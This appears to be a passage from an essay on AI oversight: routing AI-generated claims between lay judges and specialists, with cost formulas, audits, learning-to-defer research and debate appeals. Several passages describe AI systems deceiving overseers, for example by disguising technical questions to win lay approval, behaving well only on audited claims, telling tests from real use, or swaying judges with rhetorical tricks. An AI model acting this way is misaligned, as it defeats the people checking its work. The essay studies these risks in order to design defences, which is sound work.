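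This expert's overconfidence was probably not unusual. CSAFE reports that judges underestimate the error rates of most forensic methods, but by much less than lay people, lawyers and some forensic practitioners do. Years of using a method can apparently leave people with a worse idea of how often it fails. A judge who asks, under Daubert, whether the method is generally accepted could count this shared confidence in its favour. A statistician from outside the profession would be a better check than a second practitioner.

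Specialists may also have a stake in the answer. The National Research Council points out that an unpaid expert may still want to promote a favourite theory or create demand for more research in his field. Someone who studies AI systems may depend on a developer for access to its models. Disclosing such ties helps a lay judge only if she can find a specialist without them.

Few specialists can cover a whole claim. Kim and colleagues matched every paper with a scientist from its subfield and needed 45 people for 82 papers. The breast implant panel had an immunologist, an epidemiologist, a toxicologist and a rheumatologist because the claim involved all four fields.

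Splitting a claim between specialists leaves the connections between their parts unchecked. Suppose a programmer confirms that an update closes a security hole, and an engineer confirms that the patient monitors work with the new version. Both may be right, yet installing the update could restart the network and cut the monitors off from the nurses' station for ten minutes. The programmer may consider the restart routine, and the engineer may not know about it. Someone has to ask each of them what they are assuming about the other's part, and a lay judge can do that.

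### When there are too few specialists

AI systems can now produce technical claims faster than specialists can read them. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference on the mathematics of computation, received about 800 papers a year in 2025 and 2026. Its public list for 2027 has 1,665.

STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important problems without understanding the problem or the field. If every paper needed three reviews and the 99 members of the programme committee wrote them all, each member would write about 50 reviews, compared with 24 if there were 800 papers. Outside reviewers help, but they come from the same field and other conferences need them too. Submissions to the machine learning conference ICLR rose from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year.

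STOC now limits each author to five papers, publishes submissions with their authors' names, and requires a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. Authors may use it to help with the slides, but according to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, a human author has to give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the talks, which would last almost 700 hours in total (1,665 talks of 25 minutes each), but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

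The video partly replaces the hard question of whether the proof is right with the easier question of whether the author understands it. That suits a conference, where people come to learn from the speakers, but it would be a worse test of whether a claim is true, since an author may be unable to explain a correct proof that an AI system wrote or may explain a flawed one well. The rule also makes authors do some work before they can ask for a specialist's time. A hospital could similarly require a staff member to read an AI report and be able to explain its conclusions and the reasons for them before sending it to the pharmacist.

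### Relying on a specialist whose work is secret

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two attacks that the company's researchers found with an AI model. One is on HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital messages, and the other is on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Outside cryptographers could read about the attacks and check them for mistakes.

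The public could not do the same with the discoveries that followed. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that on December 2 three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had told the government promptly and were withholding their methods.

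The secrecy makes sense because a published attack would help criminals before anyone could replace the affected systems. But it forces nearly everyone, including most cryptographers, to take the claim on trust. Ollie Whitehouse, the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that the discovery was new and valid. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, adds that the NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. The British confirmation is strong extra evidence if the NCSC's own mathematicians checked the result, but weak if they relied on the American analysis.

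The National Security Agency (NSA), one of the three US agencies, also has mixed interests because it both protects American communications and breaks foreign ones. It could have a reason to keep a useful weakness secret, so its warning that the weaknesses exist is somewhat easier to believe than its reassurance that they pose no immediate threat. On the day of the joint announcement, the NSA also told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption.

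*Confused by warnings?* (Kobie, 2026) presented these two statements as a disagreement within the government. Both could be right, because an enemy can record encrypted military messages now and read them years later, while most people's messages will have lost their value by then. A member of the public cannot find out whether this is why the statements differed.

Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues that the government should brief independent cryptographers and let them speak. He also wants the public explanation to come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets civilian encryption standards, rather than the NSA. Briefing outsiders carries some risk of a leak, but a few people with different employers could confirm that the problem is serious without describing it. A developer with secret evidence about a dangerous AI capability could offer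 outside specialists the same kind of access.

Lay people can check some of what the companies do. Anthropic and OpenAI say they will move their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned. If they do, they will have made a real effort that fits their claim, but nobody could tell from this how serious the weaknesses are.

### When no specialist is competent

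An AI system may eventually produce results that no specialist can follow. People can still check some of these results by testing whether they work. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that the attack on HAWK runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret key, even if nobody understands why the attack works.

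The AES result is harder to confirm because it is a subtler claim about how much faster an attack could be. A proof in Lean could help, but a specialist would often still have to check the formal statement, as with VP ≠ VNP. She may be able to do that even when she can't follow the proof.

Reviewers can also test an AI system on problems whose answers they have hidden from it. If the system finds the flaws they planted in a hundred programs, they have some reason to trust its findings on a program they cannot assess, provided the flaws there are similar. They have less reason to do so if the system could distinguish tests from real use.

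Some important claims allow none of these checks. Suppose a developer says that its new model would never help anyone sabotage a power station. One failure would disprove this, but no number of successful tests can prove it, and nobody knows how to define "sabotage" formally so that it covers every case. A panel of specialists could examine the evidence and report what they had looked for. If they also certified that the claim was true, they would be going beyond their competence, and a lay judge who saw only their credentials might not realise it.

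## Rules for sending a question to a lay judge or a specialist

An overseer can't send every question to specialists, because they are too scarce and too often wrong. She can choose which questions to send them by sorting questions by subject in advance, by escalating those a lay judge is unsure about, or by picking some at random.

### Subject lists, confidence thresholds and audits

An overseer can sort questions by subject, using a list they write before any claims arrive. The list might assign quotations to a lay judge and trial design to a statistician. Someone then splits each new claim into questions and matches them to the list. This takes little effort, and nobody can tailor the list to a particular claim. But it sends every question on a subject to the same kind of judge, even though some flaws in a trial are obvious and others are subtle.

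When questions are sorted by confidence, a lay judge answers each one and estimates how likely she is to be right. If her estimate is below a threshold, say 80%, the question goes to a specialist, whose answer replaces hers. This rule adapts to each question, but it works only if the judge can tell when she doesn't know enough to answer well.

In a random audit, the overseer randomly selects some of the lay judge's answers for checking, regardless of how confident she was in them. A specialist answers the same questions without seeing her verdicts, and the overseer compares the two sets of answers. Auditing 5% of answers can correct only about 5% of the mistakes, so audits are mainly useful for measuring error rates, which the overseer needs for the other two rules.

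### When a specialist is worth the cost

Suppose a wrong decision costs *L*, the lay judge is wrong with probability *e*₁, the specialist is wrong with probability *e*₂, and the specialist costs an extra *c*. On average, mistakes cost *Le*₁ if the lay judge decides. If the specialist decides, the total is *Le*₂ + *c*. Escalation is therefore cheaper when

*L*(*e*₁ − *e*₂) > *c*

If a lay judge errs 30% of the time, a specialist errs 10% of the time, and the specialist costs $190 more, escalation pays when 0.2*L* is more than $190, so the stake *L* must be above $950. At a stake of $500, the overseer would spend $190 to save an average of $100. At $10,000, she would save an average of $2,000 for the same $190.

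The gap between the two error rates matters more than how often the lay judge is wrong. If a lay judge is wrong 45% of the time about a long-range forecast and a specialist 43%, spending the same $190 on the specialist is worthwhile only if a mistake would cost more than $9,500. When wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cost different amounts, the overseer has to work out the saving on each separately and add them. A specialist who makes fewer mistakes overall can still be a bad choice if wrong acceptances cost more and she makes more of them.

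The formula also treats the specialist's error rate as fixed, although tired people make more mistakes. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) tested an automated guard on 125 actions by AI agents. The guard could catch every dangerous action only by flagging nearly all the safe ones too. When the reviewer could tire, the safest policy was to escalate only some of the actions. AI personas stood in for human reviewers, so the size of the effect is uncertain. As an illustration, suppose a specialist misjudges 10% of cases when she reviews 50 a day and 25% when she reviews 100. If she takes all 100, she makes 25 mistakes. If a lay judge with a 30% error rate takes half of them, the two make 20 mistakes in total.

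### Escalating only the unsure judgments

A lay judge who is wrong 30% of the time overall may be wrong much more often when she feels unsure. Suppose that her 100 judgments divide like this:

| | Judgments | Wrong | Escalation pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | 40 | 20 | $475 |
| Sure | 60 | 10 | $2,850 |

The last column shows the formula's result for each row, assuming the specialist is still wrong 10% of the time and costs $190 per judgment. If the stake is between the two figures, the overseer should escalate only the unsure judgments. That leaves 14 mistakes (10 from the lay judge and 4 from the specialist) and costs $7,600. Escalating everything would leave 10 mistakes and cost $19,000.

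This scheme fails when the judge is confident in her wrong answers. Suppose she still makes 30 mistakes, but 24 of them are among the 60 answers she is sure about. Escalating the other 40 now leaves 28 mistakes, while escalating 40 answers at random would leave 22 on average.

Carro and colleagues found that people's confidence was a useful but imperfect guide to whether they were right. Even among judgments made with confidence of at least 85 out of 100, a quarter were wrong. Only 28% of judgments met that threshold, so an overseer using it would have escalated the other 72%.

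AI judges make confident errors too. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) counted the mistakes that several models made when they were at least 90% confident. A rule that escalates only judgments below 90% confidence would miss all of these. On one benchmark, only 6% of GPT-4.1's confident judgments were wrong, but it was confident so often that these errors made up 53% of its mistakes. For the newer GPT-5.2, the share was 28%.

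Escalating by confidence also saves little when the first judge is weak. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), a small model judged each item and passed the ones it was unsure of to a much stronger model, which by itself was right 91.7% of the time on one benchmark. With a good first judge, the two models together matched that score while escalating only 17% of items, but with a weak one they escalated 80% and still fell slightly short. Escalating the items the weak judge was unsure of still worked better than escalating items at random. Lay people judging unfamiliar science probably resemble the weak judge.

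The overseer should set the threshold by testing the judge. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, give a procedure for AI judges:

1. Collect a sample of questions that people have already answered.
2. Begin with a threshold near 100% and count how often the judge is wrong above it.
3. Allow for bad luck by calculating the highest error rate that could plausibly have produced this count.
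4. Lower the threshold step by step, and stop before that rate passes the chosen limit.

In one test, the AI judges had to agree with people's preferences between summaries at least 90% of the time. When Jung and colleagues treated GPT-4's confidence as accurate, it met the target in 42% of 1,000 trials. Their procedure, which used 500 human-labelled examples and a series of three models, met it in 91%, but left 44% of the summaries undecided. An overseer could test lay judges in the same way, but the guarantee covers only questions like those in the sample, so it would mean little if an AI system learned to give the judge a different sort of question.

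### The five questions about the blood thinner

In the hospital example, an AI report recommends switching patients to a new blood thinner. Suppose acting on a wrong answer to any of the four factual questions would cost the hospital $20,000. All figures here are invented.

| Question | Lay error | Specialist error | Extra cost | Escalation pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the report quote the trial correctly? | 3% | 2% | $250 | $25,000 |
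| Could the trial's design show the effect? | 35% | 15% | $600 | $3,000 |
| Would the effect hold for this hospital's patients? | 45% | 20% | $400 | $1,600 |
| Is the cost figure right? | 20% | 5% | $450 | $3,000 |
| Is the reduction in bleeding worth the cost? | No answer key | No answer key | | |

With $20,000 at stake, the quotation stays with the lay judge, and the trial's design and its relevance to these patients go to specialists. If the stake were above $25,000, the quotation would also go to a specialist. The other two assignments are less sensitive to the stake. The trial's design would go back to the lay judge only if the hospital had overestimated the stake by a factor of more than six.

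Under the formula, the cost figure would also go to the pharmacist, but a cheaper arrangement is nearly as accurate. Suppose the pharmacist spends ten minutes, for $60, listing items the report may have left out, and this cuts the lay judge's error rate from 20% to 6%. A full check by the pharmacist would cost another $390 and remove one more percentage point of error, so it is worth adding only if an error would cost more than $39,000. An overseer who compares only a lay judge working alone with a specialist would miss this combined option.

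If a mistake could kill someone, the stake is far above $25,000, and under the formula even the quotation would go to a specialist. A second lay reader would probably be better value, because two people seldom make a careless mistake in the same place.

The last question has no error rates, so the formula does not apply and the hospital's board should decide. Checking the quotation first also makes sense, because if the report misquotes the trial, the hospital can send the report back before paying any specialist.

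### Dividing ratings between people and an AI system

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested sorting by confidence at Google DeepMind, with an AI system as the first judge and ordinary people as the second. The task was to decide whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. Trained fact-checkers supplied the answer key. The AI system searched the web before each verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed.

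The AI rater judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. People recruited online were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the human majority. The researchers used the human answers for those sentences and the AI's answers for the rest, a method they call *hybridization*. This raised accuracy to 89.3%, or about 30 more correct answers. The researchers had picked the 62% threshold because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain on new ones might be smaller.

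They then tried *rater assistance*, giving people help from an AI system while they judge. Bridgers (2024), in *Scalable Oversight*, explains how to detect whether raters trust this help too much or too little. They trust it too much if they do worse with the assistant than alone when it is wrong, and too little if they still make mistakes when it is right.

On the 280 difficult sentences, individual raters were right 67.3% of the time without help and 73.3% when they saw the AI's search results and the quotations it had selected. When they also saw its reasoning and verdicts, they were right on 86% of the sentences it had judged correctly, but did significantly worse than unaided raters on those it had misjudged. Overall, this fuller help did not clearly improve accuracy. Raters still relied too much on the AI when offered a bonus for accuracy. Showing them arguments for both verdicts, as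 in a one-round debate, avoided this over-reliance but did not make them more accurate.

With the quotations and a majority vote, people judged 84.5% of the difficult sentences correctly, which brought the combined accuracy to 91.3%. Some of them had taken part in earlier rounds, so practice may explain part of the improvement. In a later round, unaided raters had improved so much that the quotations no longer clearly helped, and seeing the AI's verdict and confidence made raters less accurate. An overseer therefore has to keep testing which threshold and form of help work best as her judges gain experience.

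The same precaution makes sense when a lay judge sends a question to a human specialist. The specialist should see the passages the lay judge found, but should reach her own answer before she sees the lay judge's verdict.

### Learning to defer

Computer scientists study this kind of sorting as *learning to defer*, in which a model learns to answer questions and to recognise which ones to hand to an expert. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that if only accuracy matters, the model should hand over a case when the expert is more likely than the model to be right. Adding a charge for the expert's time to this rule gives the escalation condition for a single case.

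They also show why it can be a mistake to train the first judge alone and decide afterwards what to escalate. In their example, an expert handles the larger of two groups of cases perfectly. A simple model trained on both groups does badly on both, because no simple rule fits them all. It would do better to learn only the smaller group and leave the rest to the expert. An overseer could likewise train lay judges on the questions they will keep, such as checking quotations, instead of teaching them a little about all of pharmacology.

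Other parts of the theory are harder to apply when both judges are people. A model can answer thousands of past cases overnight, but an overseer may have only a few hundred human answers to estimate error rates from. People also learn and tire, and they may take less care if they expect a specialist to catch their mistakes. If several specialists are available, the sorter must also choose among them, as *Learning to Defer to a Population* (2024) points out. *When More Experts Hurt* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows that having several experts makes learning harder, because the system must also work out which one to trust.

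*Predicting Annotation Difficulty to Improve Task Routing and Model Performance* (Yang, Tar and colleagues, 2019) studied how to divide work between lay people and specialists. The task was to mark the words that described the patients, treatments and outcomes in summaries of medical trials. A model predicted from the wording which sentences lay workers would find difficult, and medical experts then marked the summaries predicted to be hardest. A program trained on the combined lay and expert work did better than one trained on work in which the experts had marked summaries chosen at random.

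The lay workers' marks were usually right, but they missed a lot that the experts marked. Disagreement among lay workers correlated only weakly with difficulty, at about 0.3. That figure is rough because Yang and colleagues had to estimate difficulty by comparing the lay workers with a program. Still, the weak correlation is a reason to escalate some questions even when lay judges agree, since they may all have missed the same thing.

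Sorting questions before anyone answers them can help even when all the judges are specialists. *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions* (2018) trained models to predict from a patient's data whether doctors would disagree about the diagnosis. A hospital could use such a prediction to arrange a second opinion in advance.

### Who does the sorting?

A lay judge may not notice that a question is technical. The mock jurors who dismissed the DNA match as worthless thought they were using common sense, so a rule that relied on them to ask for a statistician would have failed.

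Specialists can make the opposite mistake and claim questions that aren't theirs. A cardiologist might treat the question of whether fewer bleeds are worth a new drug's price as a clinical one. She may also earn more by taking more cases. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025) describes related attacks on automated sorters, in which someone alters a case to send it to a less accurate expert or to an associate who profits from the work.

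An AI system can disguise a technical question as an everyday one. Instead of asking whether a trial's result holds for frail patients, it might write, "The trial included people over 75. Your patients are over 75. Does the trial cover them?" Many people would confidently say yes. Neither a subject list nor a confidence threshold would then send the question to a specialist. The system need not intend this, since training that rewards a lay judge's approval rewards any wording that gets it.

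Judges may not notice when this happens. Liu and colleagues had 369 people each judge one AI debate about a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used extra length, jargon, logical fallacies or an early framing of the case. Together, these moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points, although the experiment was too small to confirm an effect for any single trick. Only 30% of judges could say which side had used a trick. People who can't see that a style has swayed their verdict are unlikely to notice if it has also made them too confident to ask for help.

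As a precaution, someone independent can write and sort the questions before reading the AI's arguments. A specialist can then check the wording and answers of a sample of the questions left with lay judges. If a specialist says a question needs expertise, a different specialist should answer it, so that nobody can gain work by saying expertise is needed.

### Letting a debater demand a specialist

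In a debate, the losing side has a reason to notice when a lay judge has decided something she did not understand. The overseer could let either debater demand a specialist and deduct points for demands that fail. Suppose a win is worth 10 points and a failed demand loses 5. A losing debater with probability *r* of getting the verdict reversed gains on average by demanding a specialist if 10*r* > 5(1 − *r*), or when *r* is above one-third. If specialists are right 90% of the time, a losing debater should demand one if he has the right answer and usually should not if he has the wrong one.

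Sending only appealed debates to specialists could work better than sending them everything. Suppose a lay judge decides 100 debates and gets 30 wrong. The honest side appeals all 30, and the specialist corrects 27 of them, leaving 3 mistakes. If the specialist had decided all 100, she would have made 10 mistakes, because she would also have got wrong some debates that the lay judge got right.

The result is worse if a dishonest debater can predict the specialist's mistakes. The debater would then appeal the 7 correct verdicts that she would wrongly reverse, and the total would return to 10. It is worse still if the honest debater doesn't know it is right, or cannot find the flaw in an obfuscated argument, because then nobody appeals. Two copies of the same model may also share the mistake.

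The overseer could cap the number of demands as well as charge for them. UK AISI's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes a similar cap on the share of the human judge's answers that one debater can overwrite. A reply to a comment there suggests raising the limit until it starts to interfere with useful work, then lowering it a little. The reply concedes that this sets the limit by what is practical, not what is safe.

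### Making audits work

A random audit can find confident errors that neither debater reports. If a specialist checks 200 answers and 20 are wrong, the error rate is about 10%, give or take 4 points. Grouping the audited answers by the judge's confidence shows whether the judge is right more often when more confident. A small audit that finds no errors is weak evidence of accuracy, since a judge who is wrong 5% of the time has almost a 5% chance of passing 60 checks without a mistake.

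When lay judges are accurate, the specialist's errors can outnumber theirs. Suppose the lay judge is wrong about 5% of yes-or-no questions, the specialist is wrong about 10%, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on about 14% of the questions, and the lay judge will be right in roughly two-thirds of those disagreements. A second specialist should therefore examine the disagreements before anyone counts them as lay errors.

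Auditors may also stop paying attention because, as AISI notes, it is hard to stay alert for a rare failure when almost all the work is acceptable. The overseer can test this by planting a few known errors and counting how many the auditor finds.

Audits can discourage false claims if the penalty is large enough. When an audit covers 5% of claims and always detects a false one, a system that gains 1 point from each undetected falsehood must lose more than 19 points when caught, because 0.05 × 19 = 0.95 × 1. If the auditor misses one false claim in ten, the penalty must exceed about 21 points. An honest system also receives this heavy penalty when the auditor mistakes a true claim for a false one, which is another reason to get a second opinion before penalizing. The AI system must not be able to predict which claims will be drawn for audit, or it could behave well only on those.

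### Mixed questions and "undecided"

Some questions need both kinds of judge. For example, a clinician estimates how many bleeds the new blood thinner would prevent, and the board decides whether that is enough. The clinician should give a number and a range instead of calling the drug "worthwhile" or "safe", because those words imply a decision about how much risk to accept. Patients and board members should also list the outcomes they care about before she starts, so that she isn't the only one deciding which outcomes to count.

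A lay judge should also be able to answer "undecided". Suppose the stake is $10,000. With the error rates and fee from the first example, a lay decision costs an average of $3,000 in mistakes, and a specialist's decision costs $1,190 including her fee. If leaving the question open costs $800 in total, waiting is better than either decision. If waiting costs more than $1,190, the specialist should decide.

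A judge may answer "undecided" because they lack the skill to decide or because nobody has the necessary evidence. A specialist helps only when the judge lacks the skill. For example, if the trial included no frail patients, the useful next step may be to look for another trial. *READY or Not* (2026) makes a similar distinction for AI systems that review medical cases. The system can answer that data are missing or that the case is medically ambiguous, and a separate measure of its reliability determines whether a person reviews that answer. The researchers expected that sending every undecided case to a person would waste reviewers' time, but on their benchmark it was no more expensive. An overseer could therefore start by sending every "undecided" to a specialist and recording the reason for each, then stop sending the kinds of case that specialists cannot resolve.
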